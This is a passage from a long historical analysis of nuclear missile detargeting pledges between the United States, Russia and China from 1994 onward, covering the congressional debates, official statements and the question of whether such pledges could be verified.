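- how long Russia would need to retarget a missile that it had detargeted
- whether such a missile would automatically go back to an American target if launched by accident.

The last two followed up on Blair's testimony to Weldon's subcommittee that March. Blair had put the time at ten seconds and described an automatic switch. Weldon told the House that the president should "put up or shut up." He also said that the amendment would make Clinton certify that no missiles were pointed at America, though its text did not require this.

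Ronald Dellums, a California Democrat, led the opposition but said that he agreed with Weldon on the substance. He objected that nobody could meet the demand. A president can certify that something is so, but certifying "whether" it is possible to verify a target made little sense to him, and he asked how anyone could certify the time a Russian crew would need. Dellums wanted a report instead, along with new efforts to make detargeting verifiable. Weldon admitted that probably no wording would work. He said that the Defense Department had told Congress in a report the year before that it could not verify the targeting, and that Clinton had kept making the claim. The report he meant was probably Perry's letter.

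Dellums was right about two of the three certifications. The time needed and the automatic switch both depended on Russian equipment that no American could inspect, so the president could only have certified an intelligence estimate. But the third question, whether the pledge could be verified, was easy to answer, and Perry had already said that it could not.

The amendment lost on a voice vote, and Weldon demanded a recorded vote. He won it 290 to 100, according to the Congressional Record (1997), and many Democrats voted with him.

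Congress then rewrote the amendment, largely as Dellums had wanted. Section 1301 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 105–85* (1997), enacted that November, required a report but no certifications. It kept Weldon's question about accidental launches and added five more. Two covered unauthorized launches, one by the Russian General Staff and one by lower-level people who had obtained the codes or could override them. The other three covered how plausible an accidental launch was compared with a deliberate one, how much worse a stray missile would be if Russia had not detargeted it, and how detargeting benefited national security. These questions are better than Weldon's because they separate the different ways a launch might happen. However, the new version dropped the questions about verification and retargeting time, so the president no longer had to sign a statement admitting that he could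 not check what he had been telling voters. The section also didn't call for any work on verification, which Dellums had requested too.

Whatever report the president sent does not appear to be public. It may have been classified, as a similar report on Russian military doctrine was in 1994. Senator William Cohen, who became Clinton's defense secretary in 1997, had complained that the administration classified that earlier report "from cover to cover".

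The next section of the law set a much stricter standard for steps that would actually have lowered readiness. If the administration agreed with Russia to take warheads off missiles early, the president had to tell Congress whether the United States could adequately verify Russian compliance. If he said it could not, funding for that year stopped. The detargeting pledge had faced no such test because it needed no money from Congress and took no weapon out of service.

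### The administration's reply

Shortly before Clinton's trip to China in June 1998, his press secretary, Mike McCurry, defended the pledge by saying that detargeting added "some measure of stability" to deterrence. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1998), he agreed with experts that either side could quickly change the targets back, but said that a country that makes such an agreement is also commenting on its doctrine. He added that a missile without a target is not on a hair trigger in anticipation of a first strike. The claims about doctrine and the hair trigger were both wrong, because the pledge had changed neither the war plans nor the missiles' readiness.

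The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, addressed the broader claim about all nuclear missiles. That claim had become awkward because Clinton was about to ask China to stop aiming missiles at the United States. Bacon said that Clinton had nearly always tied the statement to Russia, that there might have been one exception, and that "if he forgot to mention Russia, it was a mistake." Waller replied that there had been at least 32 exceptions and that the White House had never corrected any of them, and the list of exceptions contradicts Bacon's answer.

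Dismantlement is a much better defense. Clinton often mentioned it together with the pledge, as when he told the Iowa legislature in April 1995 that Russian missiles no longer pointed at America's children and that "those nuclear weapons are being destroyed every day." Both countries were taking weapons apart under START I, with inspectors watching, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were giving up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Listeners who concluded that the nuclear danger had fallen since the 1980s were right, though detargeting had little to do with it. Yet Clinton usually led with the pledge, which nobody could confirm, probably because it was short and everyone could picture it.

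The slogan did not stop the administration from working on other dangers. In September 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to share early warning of missile launches. The briefing on the agreement, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, openly described the problems with Russia's warning system, including budget difficulties, system failures and the loss of radars in other former Soviet republics. One of those radars, in Latvia, had closed the day before. Sharing warnings helps with false alarms, but the agreement came more than three years after the Norwegian rocket incident.

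### Did the slogan make Americans complacent?

Weldon thought the slogan had done real harm. He argued that voters who believe there is no threat want lower defense spending, and that they believe the commander in chief. In his view, they stopped worrying when Clinton told them repeatedly that no missiles were pointed at their children, and this shaped the debate on missile defense. Waller also blamed the slogan for "a profound sense of complacency", but he more cautiously called public ignorance one reason there was no wider agreement on building a defense.

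Neither man cited a poll, and there do not seem to be any that test the claim directly. The effect of a slogan is hard to separate from that of the Soviet Union's collapse, which had given Americans a much better reason to relax. Defense spending was falling well before Clinton took office. On the day of Weldon's amendment, another Republican, Duncan Hunter, told the House that the budget was $140 billion below its 1985 level. Weldon himself had pointed to a different explanation in March, when he said Americans were shocked to learn that the country had no defense against Russian missiles. If many voters assumed a shield already existed, they had no reason to demand one, whatever Clinton said about targets.

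There is some evidence that Clinton used the line against missile defense. In Des Moines and Duluth in November 1994, he mocked the Republicans for promising to "bring back Star Wars", President Reagan's missile defense program, while also cutting taxes and balancing the budget. Later in the same speeches, he said no missiles were pointed at the local children. But in the excerpts on the list, he objected to Star Wars because the Republican promises would cost a trillion dollars. In April 1996, Perry said the country needed no missile defense because missiles did not then threaten it. He acknowledged that a Russian or Chinese missile might still arrive by accident or without authorization, but considered the chance remote. That June, Senate Democrats filibustered a bill to deploy a missile defense.

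The arguments in Congress point to other obstacles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the missile defenses the United States could build, and Clinton wanted to keep it. The original bill had called for deploying defenses at several sites. In a 1995 Senate debate, the sponsors of a compromise said that it would clarify American policy toward the treaty (govinfo, the government's document service). In its paper *The ABM*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favored missile defense, also blamed Clinton's adherence to the treaty. By 1997 the two sides' differences over dates had narrowed, as the Republican senator Lugar (1997) noted in his proposal for common ground, *Defend the United States of America Act of 1997*.

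Congress did not act as if it had been lulled, either. On the day the House passed Weldon's amendment, it also rejected, by 253 votes to 145, an amendment to end production of the Trident II missile. The sponsor of that second amendment had argued that the nuclear threat from the former Soviet Union was now much smaller. In March 1998 the Congressional Record (1998) reprinted a newspaper account of the Norwegian rocket incident that warned that launch procedures left over from the Cold War could still go disastrously wrong.

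In May 1999 the House gave final approval to a missile defense bill that Weldon had sponsored. The vote was 345 to 71, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 143*. If detargeting had made Congress complacent, the effect had worn off by then, even though the pledge with Russia was still in force and China had made one too. Other events probably did more to change minds. In July 1998 a commission that Congress had revived in the 1997 defense law warned that countries such as North Korea could develop long-range missiles with little notice, and in August North Korea fired a rocket over Japan.

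The vote does not completely refute Weldon, because it came after Clinton had mostly stopped using the slogan, and the law set no date and left funding to later votes. The slogan could have helped delay missile defense for a few years, but the treaty, the cost and the lack of a new threat would explain the delay without it.

The *National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, which became law that July, made it U.S. policy to build a defense against limited missile attacks, "whether accidental, unauthorized, or deliberate", as soon as the technology allowed. Less than three years earlier, Lake had said that detargeting had eliminated the risk of an accidental attack.

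## The China-Russia pledge of September 1994

On September 3, 1994, less than eight months after the Moscow Declaration, Yeltsin and President Jiang Zemin of China made a similar promise not to target strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. They also promised that neither country would be the first to use nuclear weapons against the other, which Clinton and Yeltsin had not promised. Jiang was the first Chinese head of state to visit Moscow since Mao Zedong in 1957, according to *Moscow visit will boost ties* (Chen, 1994).

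Official descriptions of the statement are short. China's State Council Information Office (1995) summarized it in a white paper as a statement on no first use and on "not targeting their respective strategic nuclear weapons at each other". The statement's formal title, which appears in a list of agreements in China Daily's *Full text of White Paper on Arms Control* (2005), also lists no first use before detargeting. Neither white paper mentions a definition of targeting, an inspection or a deadline, whereas the Moscow Declaration had set a date.

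### Two promises for different dangers

Detargeting could matter if a fault launched a missile, while a no-first-use promise addresses only a leader's choice to attack.

The no-first-use promise covers nuclear weapons of every range, but the targeting promise, like the US-Russian pledge, leaves out shorter-range ones. This gap mattered less between the United States and Russia, because most of those weapons could not cross an ocean. China and Russia share a land border of about 4,300 kilometers, so a war between them could easily have begun with shorter-range weapons.

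Neither half of the pledge covers false warnings. A leader who fires because he wrongly believes enemy missiles are on their way would break the no-first-use promise while thinking he was keeping it.

The promises fit together for a country that intends to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation and expects some of them to survive an attack, because it can keep its missiles unaimed and slow to fire. China's forces roughly matched this description. Western military officials said at the time that China did not target its ballistic missiles in advance, according to The Roanoke Times' *2 Giants Are Foes No More* (1994), a reprinted New York Times report. China also stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Russia kept missiles ready to launch on warning, which is compatible with a no-first-use promise as long as the warning is correct. But a Chinese planner could not have told from those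 missiles whether Russia was preparing to strike first or to retaliate.

### What each country gave up

China gave up almost nothing with the pledge. If the Western officials were right, it had no missile settings to change. And since its first nuclear test in October 1964, it had promised never to use nuclear weapons first against anyone.

Russia probably did not have to change many settings either. If it had already set its strategic missiles to the zero flight plan under its agreement with the United States, they were no longer aimed at China. It may have had other strategic weapons aimed only at China, but nobody seems to have reported any changes to them.

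The main new commitment was therefore Russia's promise not to use nuclear weapons first against China. In November 1993, ten months before Yeltsin made this promise, Russia had adopted a military doctrine that dropped the Soviet Union's general no-first-use pledge. The promise does not strictly contradict the doctrine, since a government can keep the option of first use in general and make an exception for one neighbor. But it fits poorly with the usual explanation for the 1993 change, which is that Russia's conventional forces had become too weak to rely on. That reason applied to the Chinese border as much as anywhere. By China's own count, its armed forces still had 3.2 million people in 1990, even after large cuts.

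Russian officials may have seen the promise as a diplomatic courtesy that they would set aside if China invaded. Or Yeltsin may have given up an option that his generals might have wanted in a losing war, in which case the promise was a real sacrifice and China learned something from it. The first reading seems somewhat more likely, because the promise came with no known change to Russia's forces, and China had just seen Moscow drop an eleven-year-old pledge by rewriting its doctrine. Still, the promise had some value, since Russia could easily have offered only detargeting, as it had to the United States.

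In 1997, Blair still listed Beijing among the wartime targets to which a stray Russian missile might revert. Storing Beijing as a target would not have broken either promise, because the target was inactive in peacetime and Russia could have been keeping it for retaliation. But if Blair was right, the targeting promise would not have protected Beijing from an accidental Russian launch, the one danger it was suited to prevent.

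In January 1994, China sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft treaty under which all five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection of essays by Chinese experts, presents the September statement as a result of that effort. China wanted the same promise from the United States, and Russia's signature presumably helped it argue that the idea was practical.

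China has changed how it presents the pledge. The 1995 white paper mentions it among measures to build trust with neighbors, next to a border agreement with India. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) lists it under nuclear disarmament, as part of the case for a no-first-use treaty. The same paper describes China's nuclear policy as the most stable and predictable of any nuclear state's. So China has used the pledge partly as a credential abroad, one that required no change in Chinese policy.

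### Did the pledge improve relations?

Relations between China and Russia improved greatly in the 1990s. In the 1960s their troops had fought along the border, and many people thought another world war might start there. By April 1996 the two countries were calling each other strategic partners. The pledge came in the middle of this period, so it could have helped cause the improvement or only reflected it.

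Much of the improvement in relations came before the pledge. Between 1985 and 1987, China cut its armed forces by about a million people. The 1995 white paper says that by then the military was moving from constantly preparing for a massive invasion to peacetime development. China and the Soviet Union officially reconciled in 1989, according to an Associated Press report in Stars and Stripes (1994). Before the Soviet Union dissolved, the two governments agreed on principles for reducing their forces near the border, and in May 1991 they settled most of the border's eastern section. Trade almost doubled over three years, to a record $7.68 billion in 1993. In July 1994, two months before the pledge, China and Russia signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities.

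Reporters who covered the summit saw it as confirming a change that had already happened. The New York Times report said tensions "had cooled a while ago" and the economic agreements mattered more than the arms control. *Sino-Russian deal*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Independent, said the summit reinforced a recent shift. It added that both sides stressed the limits of their new friendship and that the summit had not dealt with China's refusal to stop nuclear tests. These reports are only first impressions, but the dates support them.

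There was no obvious change of pace after September 1994 to suggest that the pledge sped up what came next. Trade fell that year, as the two governments acknowledged in 1996. The talks on border forces continued for another two and a half years. In April 1996 a Russian source still described them as friendly but "complicated", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Statement on the Sino-Russian Border*. The talks might have gone even more slowly without the pledge.

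The US-Russian pledge can be compared with this one. Yeltsin made both in 1994, and the targeting parts were nearly the same. Russia and China grew closer over the following decades, while relations between Russia and the United States eventually became hostile. A detargeting pledge evidently cannot keep relations from turning hostile by itself. The comparison is only rough because China also received a no-first-use promise and many other things differed, but those other differences look like better explanations for why the relationships diverged.

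One reason China and Russia grew closer was the end of their ideological quarrel. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia, China Say Their Ties Don't Threaten West* linked the thaw to the collapse of Communist power in Russia, although the official rapprochement had begun two years earlier. Another reason was a shared dislike of American dominance. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian and China Launch "Strategic Partnership"*, Yeltsin said in April 1996 that Jiang had firmly joined Russia in opposing NATO's expansion. A year later, the two presidents signed a declaration against any country's claim to hegemony, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia, China Find A Cause Against West* reported that they planned to counterbalance Washington's influence. Geography has also pushed the two countries together. Chatham House's *China and Russia's strategic duo endures* (2026) argues that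 neither can sustain hostility along such a long border.

There would be good reason to call the pledge a cause if Russian or Chinese negotiators had written that it made them willing to accept troop limits, or if commanders had moved forces because of it. The public record does not seem to contain such evidence. From what is known, the pledge mostly reflected an improvement in relations that was already under way, and it probably contributed little to later agreements.

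### The border agreements as a better signal

On the day of the nuclear pledge, the two foreign ministers signed a very different document, a border agreement. The *Agreement on the Western Section of the Boundary* (1994), held in PA-X, a University of Edinburgh database of peace agreements, uses the heights of peaks to describe a line through the Altai Mountains. It includes a 1:100,000 map with the border in red. The two countries had to set up a joint committee to survey the line and put markers on the ground, which would have let each side see if the other had moved one. The agreement needed ratification before it took effect.

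Marking the agreed border also required Russia to hand several pieces of land to China, which politicians in the Russian Far East fiercely opposed. Yeltsin stopped in Khabarovsk on his way to Beijing in April 1996 to calm them. A Russian government that secretly expected war with China would have been unlikely to provoke that opposition at home, so giving up the land was a more credible signal of peaceful intent than the nuclear pledge.

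The military agreements that followed were also more concrete. In April 1996 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan signed an agreement in Shanghai on building confidence along the former Sino-Soviet border. According to RFE/RL, it called for withdrawing forces from a band on each side. In April 1997 the same five countries limited the troops and equipment they could keep within 62 miles of the border, The Spokesman-Review reported. That agreement provided for inspections. An army can move back into such a zone, but it needs much longer than the ten seconds in which Blair thought Russia could re-aim its missiles, and the other side would have a good chance of noticing.

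The ceilings in these agreements applied near the border, so they did not affect missiles that could reach Beijing from deep inside Russia. China and Russia later agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, which relates more directly to nuclear weapons. Each side can at least partly check that the other is keeping this promise by comparing the notices it receives with the launches it detects.

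### From a statement to a treaty

The two countries have renewed the nuclear pledge repeatedly. In Beijing on April 25, 1996, Jiang and Yeltsin said they would continue to observe both parts of the 1994 statement, and they upgraded the relationship from the "constructive partnership" of 1994 to a "strategic partnership". The text is in the United Nations' *Joint Declaration by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (1996). They also agreed to set up a telephone hotline between their governments.

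In July 2001 Jiang and President Vladimir Putin put the pledge into a treaty. Article 2 of the *Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* (2001), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits the two countries not to use nuclear weapons first against each other "nor target strategic nuclear missiles against each other". Pacific Forum (2001) called two statements in the treaty's general principles crucial, the targeting clause and Russia's support for the "one China" position on Taiwan.

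The treaty's targeting clause is slightly narrower than the 1994 statement, at least in English. It refers to strategic missiles rather than strategic weapons, so it no longer seems to include bombers. But the treaty required ratification, which gave the promise a firmer legal basis than the US-Russian pledge had. The treaty runs for 20 years and then renews automatically for five years at a time, unless one country gives written notice a year before it expires.

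The treaty makes it harder to abandon the pledge openly. A government would have to give a year's notice and end the whole treaty, including its articles on the border, Taiwan and trade. But the treaty contains no means of checking missile settings, so it does nothing to stop a government from secretly re-aiming its missiles.

Putin and Xi Jinping extended the treaty for five years in June 2021 without changing its wording, and Fink (2021) quoted the nuclear clause in reporting the extension. When Putin visited Beijing in May 2026, close to the treaty's 25th anniversary, Xi said that China supported extending it again, as China Daily reported. The joint statement from that visit, which Xinhua published, describes the 1996 declaration and the 2001 treaty as the foundation of the relationship. Both contain the nuclear pledge, so the statement reaffirmed it at least indirectly.

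Of the four governments that received China's draft treaty in 1994, only Russia has given China a no-first-use promise. In July 2024 China again asked the other three for a no-first-use treaty, or at least a political statement. In November 2026 Xi, Putin and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, but they announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

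## The US-Chinese pledge of June 1998

In 1994, Russia had promised China not to target it with nuclear weapons or use them against it first. China also wanted both promises from the United States, but the Clinton administration offered only detargeting. The administration tried to arrange a mutual pledge before Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington in October 1997. Erlanger (1998) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* that China insisted on adding a mutual no-first-use pledge, and the attempt failed. Waller counted at least two Chinese refusals before the agreement of June 1998.

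The United States had long rejected no-first-use promises as unverifiable and essentially meaningless. A senior official also told Erlanger that there were "alliance reasons in Asia", because Japan and other countries relied on American nuclear weapons for protection. These objections are hard to reconcile, since Japan would have had no reason to mind a meaningless promise. The detargeting pledge that Washington wanted was also just as hard to verify. The worry about allies was probably the more important objection. If so, the United States refused a promise that would have required a real sacrifice, while the pledge it offered required almost none.

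### China drops its condition

In mid-June 1998 Sandra Kristoff, the White House's senior Asia adviser, was in Beijing trying to settle the summit's agenda. On June 26, with Clinton already in China, his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, could not tell reporters whether there would be a detargeting pledge. He said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry and National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998) that keeping the American position on first use was "a bottom red line".

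At a news conference in Beijing the next day, Jiang announced that neither country would aim the strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control" at the other. He then repeated that, ever since it acquired nuclear weapons, China had promised not to use them first. When a reporter asked whether the United States had made concessions to get the pledge, Clinton said that it had not and that its position on first use was unchanged. Jiang then repeated his statement, adding "full stop" after each part, according to the transcript in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin 江泽民 News Conference in Beijing, 1998* (1998). This let him put China's no-first-use promise next to the joint pledge without claiming that Clinton had agreed to no first use.

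The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on Chinese missiles updated in August 2000, records two opinions of the pledge. Some observers saw it as a major Chinese concession, since China had long used its demand for no first use to counter the American proposal. Others thought it unimportant because it was so hard to verify. The two opinions are compatible, because China gave up a bargaining position but the pledge required little of it. China could also keep asking for a no-first-use treaty, as it was still doing in 2024.

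Neither president said why China had given way. The nuclear tests by India and Pakistan that May probably helped. Clinton called the pledge a "helpful signal" to counter them, and the two presidents condemned the tests in a joint statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China-US Summit* (1998). The United States and China were asking others for restraint, so they had some reason to make a gesture of their own. The pledge set a weak example, though, because India and Pakistan could have exchanged the same promise without slowing their weapons programs.

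China may also have cared more about other parts of the summit. Jiang called Taiwan the most important and sensitive question between the two countries, and Clinton assured him in private that the United States did not support the island's independence. There is no direct evidence that China agreed to the pledge in exchange for this assurance, which Berger described as existing policy.

### A summit short of results

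Clinton faced criticism at home for the trip, the first to China by an American president since the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. He needed results, and larger deals had fallen through. In March the United States had offered China more opportunities to launch American satellites if it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports, and ended its missile cooperation with Iran. China refused, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. The South China Morning Post's *Pact 'to enhance security for both'* reported that political pressure had made Washington drop another idea, which was to lift some of its 1989 sanctions in return for tighter curbs on Chinese missile sales. The newspaper expected a detargeting pledge to have little practical use but thought it could provide a "public relations rescue".

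The summit also failed to settle the terms on which China would join the World Trade Organization. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) lists the pledge first. Berger also put it first when he went through the results for reporters (*Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998). But he was more pleased that China had agreed to "actively study" joining the group of countries that restricts missile exports, which was only a promise to consider joining.

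The pledge gave Clinton something to tell Congress, where Republicans had been shocked by a report that the CIA believed China had about 13 missiles targeted on the United States. Jiang gained at least as much, because he could tell the world that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries" with Clinton beside him and Chinese television carrying the event live.

The detargeting pledge seems to have had no document of its own, only the presidents' remarks and one sentence in the White House list. Unlike the Moscow Declaration, it set no date. A week before the announcement, a senior official had predicted that the summit would produce no general joint statement, according to the State Department's *6/19 State Dept. Briefing on Clinton China Trip* (1998). The presidents did issue joint statements on South Asia, biological weapons and landmines.

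Reporters asked Berger what "under their respective control" meant, and whether it referred to weapons at NATO bases in Europe. He said it meant all missiles under US control and that he would rather not be more specific. When another reporter asked, he offered to talk about it later. The phrase presumably left out British and French weapons.

Because the pledge covered only "strategic" nuclear weapons, it also left out China's medium-range nuclear missiles, which could not reach the United States but could reach Japan and the American bases there. In 2000 the Congressional Research Service counted about 90 launchers for these missiles and about 25 for the CSS-4, the Chinese missile that could reach the whole United States.

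At this summit, China agreed to let American officials visit the places where Chinese buyers were using high-technology American exports, such as computers, although it had earlier objected that compulsory visits would violate its sovereignty. The two governments arranged no such checks on where their missiles were aimed.

### Clinton's claim about accidents

Clinton's first reason for the pledge was that it would "completely eliminate the prospect ever of any kind of accidental launch." Detargeting does not prevent launches, so at most the pledge could have kept a missile launched by accident from hitting the other country.

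US intelligence already considered that danger very small. In a talk in Washington that September, Robert Walpole, the national intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programs, said that an accidental or unauthorized launch of a Chinese strategic missile was "highly unlikely" while current procedures lasted, because China kept its missiles unfueled and without warheads attached (Walpole 1998, *Speech by Robert D. Walpole*). He was summarizing a classified report sent to Congress in March 1998, three months before Clinton credited the pledge with removing the danger.

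The CSS-4 was a liquid-fueled missile kept in a silo. Crews had to fuel it and attach its warhead before it could be used in an attack, so a short circuit could not launch an unfueled missile at the United States. China would presumably have fueled and armed its missiles only when it feared war or was preparing to retaliate, and its crews would then have given them wartime targets. The pledge therefore probably applied only while the missiles were not ready to launch.

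The pledge does not seem to have changed the targeting of any American missile. Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon said on July 7 that US forces had been detargeted since 1994 and were not aimed at any country (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1998). The missiles most likely to be used against China had been mainly on submarines, partly because land-based missiles would have had to fly over Russia, which might have thought it was under attack (Kristensen, *The Awakening Asian Tiger*, 2000). According to the Pentagon, the Trident missiles on those submarines had held no target data in peacetime since 1994.

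This makes an earlier White House answer look odd. On June 16, a reporter asked whether American missiles were targeted at China. The press secretary, Mike McCurry, would not say, replying that "we live in a world of deterrence," according to the White House transcript. He may only have been following the usual rule against discussing targets, but a plain answer would also have shown that the United States was offering China something it had already done.

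Berger had made a weaker version of Clinton's claim the day before the announcement. He said the pledge would preclude the danger of an accidental launch, which was "not insubstantial", and recalled that there used to be whole movies about swans crossing radar screens. But swans on a radar screen cause false warnings, which detargeting does not help with.

Clinton was answering a question at a live news conference and may have meant only that a stray missile would no longer hit a city, but "ever" was a rash word to use about a force that was about to change. In August 1999 China first tested the DF-31, a mobile, solid-fuel missile. Solid fuel stays in the missile, so one of the two safeguards Walpole described does not apply to it. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's nuclear modernization has since "accelerated and expanded". If China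 now keeps some missiles armed and ready to launch, the pledge could do more to protect against accidents today than it could in 1998, provided that China observes it.

### Still "targeted" in September

At the July 7 briefing, a reporter suggested that the two governments had not worked out any details of the pledge. Bacon neither confirmed nor denied this. He said that he was not up on the details, that it would not be surprising if some remained open, and that officials would work them out "as necessary". He did not answer the reporter's question about whether either side might visit the other's arsenal. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear how either country had carried out the pledge.

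In his September speech, Walpole said that China had about 20 CSS-4 missiles and that most of them "are targeted against the United States." He expected the number of Chinese warheads aimed at the United States to grow. The speech came less than three months after the presidents' announcement, and it sounded like an accusation that China had broken its pledge.

Walpole did not make that accusation, and the timing counts against it, since the report he was describing was written before the pledge. The CIA figure that had alarmed Republicans in the spring was about 13 missiles, which is also most of 20, so he may have been repeating the older estimate. But later American documents used the same language. In May 1999 the House Select Committee (1999), which was investigating Chinese espionage, described the CSS-4s as "targeted on U.S. cities". The Congressional Research Service, in a 2000 report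 that also described the pledge, wrote that most of China's intercontinental missiles were believed to be targeted at American cities.

These writers most likely meant the missiles' wartime purpose, not their peacetime setting. An analyst can infer a missile's purpose from its range, and the CSS-4 could fly about 13,000 kilometers, much farther than China needed to reach Russia or India. The Congressional Research Service also linked the targeting of cities to China's doctrine of striking back after an attack. Walpole himself described the missiles as having no fuel and no warheads, which does not fit weapons that are aimed and ready to launch. If he was talking about purpose, his statement and Jiang's promise could both have been true.

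However, nobody outside China could tell whether its forces had changed anything. If Jiang had given no orders after the news conference, American intelligence would probably have seen the same missiles in the same silos. So there is no good evidence that China either broke or kept the pledge.

American war plans for China grew during the same period. In 1982 planners had taken China out of the main US nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, and moved it to a separate, less prominent one. In November 1997, a month after Jiang's visit to Washington, Clinton signed new guidance that let planners broaden the list of Chinese facilities they might strike. According to Kristensen, they put China back in the main plan in October 1998, four months after the pledge. He describes two limited options, each using a handful of submarine and bomber weapons against Chinese leaders, nuclear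 forces and critical industries, and says reserve forces covered dozens of other targets. He relied partly on Bruce Blair for these details and warns that they are unclear.

These plans, like China's, did not break the pledge, but they show how little it restrained either country. The trade newsletter Inside the Pentagon reported the change in January 1999. A Chinese official who read about it had about as much reason to feel deceived as an American who heard Walpole's speech.

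### Belgrade and afterwards

Clinton's second reason for the pledge was that it would show "mutual confidence and trust". That trust was severely tested on May 7, 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo and killed three people. The United States said it had struck the wrong building. Many Chinese did not believe this, and their government suspended military contacts and arms control talks. A direct telephone line between the two presidents had opened a year earlier, but Jiang did not speak to Clinton for about a week.

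The bombs were conventional, so the pledge did not apply, and the usual accounts of the crisis do not mention it. Still, the case is relevant because the pledge was supposed to help with accidents. If a stray nuclear missile had landed in the sea off China, American leaders would have had to persuade Chinese leaders that it was a mistake. Eleven months after the summit, China was reluctant to accept that explanation for a few conventional bombs. China might have been even more suspicious without the pledge, but nothing in its response suggests this.

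The idea of a partnership was also losing support in Washington. On May 25 the House Select Committee published its findings on Chinese theft of nuclear secrets. The next day the Los Angeles Times' *Report Sharpens Edginess With China* recalled Clinton's argument that China could become a "strategic partner" and sided with the skeptics. In July 1998 Waller had called the pledge a "fig leaf". If Clinton did mean it to quiet worries about Chinese missiles, it failed, since members of Congress were talking about those missiles more than ever.

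In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. The two governments argued over who was to blame and whether the United States would apologize. Missile targets again had no obvious part in the dispute. Taiwan was a more likely cause of war, and the pledge did not cover the weapons that mattered most there. In March 2000 the commander of US forces in the Pacific said that China had deployed about 200 ballistic missiles against Taiwan and was adding 50 a year. These were short-range missiles, probably with conventional warheads.

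Neither government withdrew the pledge during these years, but keeping it took no effort. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao reaffirmed it in Beijing in November 2009. The Union of Concerned Scientists called this a reversal of a 2002 decision by the Bush administration to aim nuclear weapons at China, according to Global Security Newswire's *China, U.S. Remove Each Other From Nuclear Crosshairs* (2009). This is probably the same confusion of war plans with missile settings. A leaked Pentagon review from 2002 reportedly named China as a country that nuclear planners should prepare for.

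The 2009 reaffirmation did at least put the pledge into a joint written statement (*U.S.-China Joint Statement*, USC U.S.-China Institute, 2009). The pledge takes up one sentence of a paragraph that also covers outer space and future talks on strategic issues. The statement adds no definition of targeting and no way to verify compliance.

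## The five-power declarations of 2000 and 2022

About a month after the United States and Russia issued the Moscow Declaration, Britain followed them. It agreed with Russia on February 15, 1994 that both would detarget their strategic missiles by the end of May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*. In a draft national report from 2025, the UK government made the broader claim that it had not targeted its missiles at any state since 1994, and said its submarines on patrol were at several days' notice to fire. It said such steps give leaders more time to decide. The notice period may well do that, but detargeting adds minutes at most.

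### Yeltsin in Paris

On May 27, 1997, Yeltsin met the leaders of NATO's sixteen members in Paris to sign the Founding Act, an agreement on regular consultation between Russia and the alliance. NATO was about to invite new members from Central Europe, and Yeltsin said at the ceremony that Russia still opposed this. After Clinton's speech, Yeltsin unexpectedly took the floor again. He announced, to applause, that all the weapons aimed at the countries present were "going to have their warheads removed," according to the English version in the White House's *Remarks by President Clinton, French President Chirac, Russia President Yeltsin* (1997).

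Removing warheads would have been the most serious kind of de-alerting, and the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Vow to Remove Warheads Stuns NATO* reported Yeltsin's statement as a promise to do so. According to RFE/RL, spokesmen for Russia's Defense Ministry and its missile forces told reporters that they had not heard of the decision and did not know what it meant. Clinton's press secretary, Mike McCurry, didn't know either. Some Russian speakers on the American side thought Yeltsin had used neither the usual word for detargeting nor the usual word for removing warheads.

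Officials in Moscow said the same day that Russia would replace the missiles' targeting programs with "zero flight missions" (Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin's Missile Pledge*). They also said the missiles would come off combat alert, which would have gone well beyond detargeting, but later accounts seem to omit this. On May 30 Yeltsin confirmed the detargeting in a radio address and called it a "gesture of good will" (Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin defends agreement with NATO*).

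American officials still welcomed the pledge after it was narrowed. Sandy Berger had said that removing warheads would be a much bigger step, but he still called detargeting significant and "a further confidence-building measure", according to the White House (1997). McCurry argued that it made crises safer, according to the White House transcript of his briefing. His argument is weak, because a government would be most likely to restore the targets during a crisis. When a reporter asked whether the United States would also remove warheads if Yeltsin had meant it, McCurry would not commit himself and talked about the START treaties.

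It is unclear whether Yeltsin's promise changed where any missile was aimed. The Jamestown Foundation pointed out that Russia and NATO's three nuclear powers had already detargeted each other, so the promise could only have added the alliance's other members. But Blair had testified two months earlier that Russia had put its intercontinental missiles on the zero flight plan. If so, none of those missiles could have been aimed at Germany or Italy. Either Yeltsin was offering something Russia had already done, or Russia had kept some weapons aimed at America's allies since 1994. McCurry said it was up to the Russians to describe their targeting.

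### Paragraph 10

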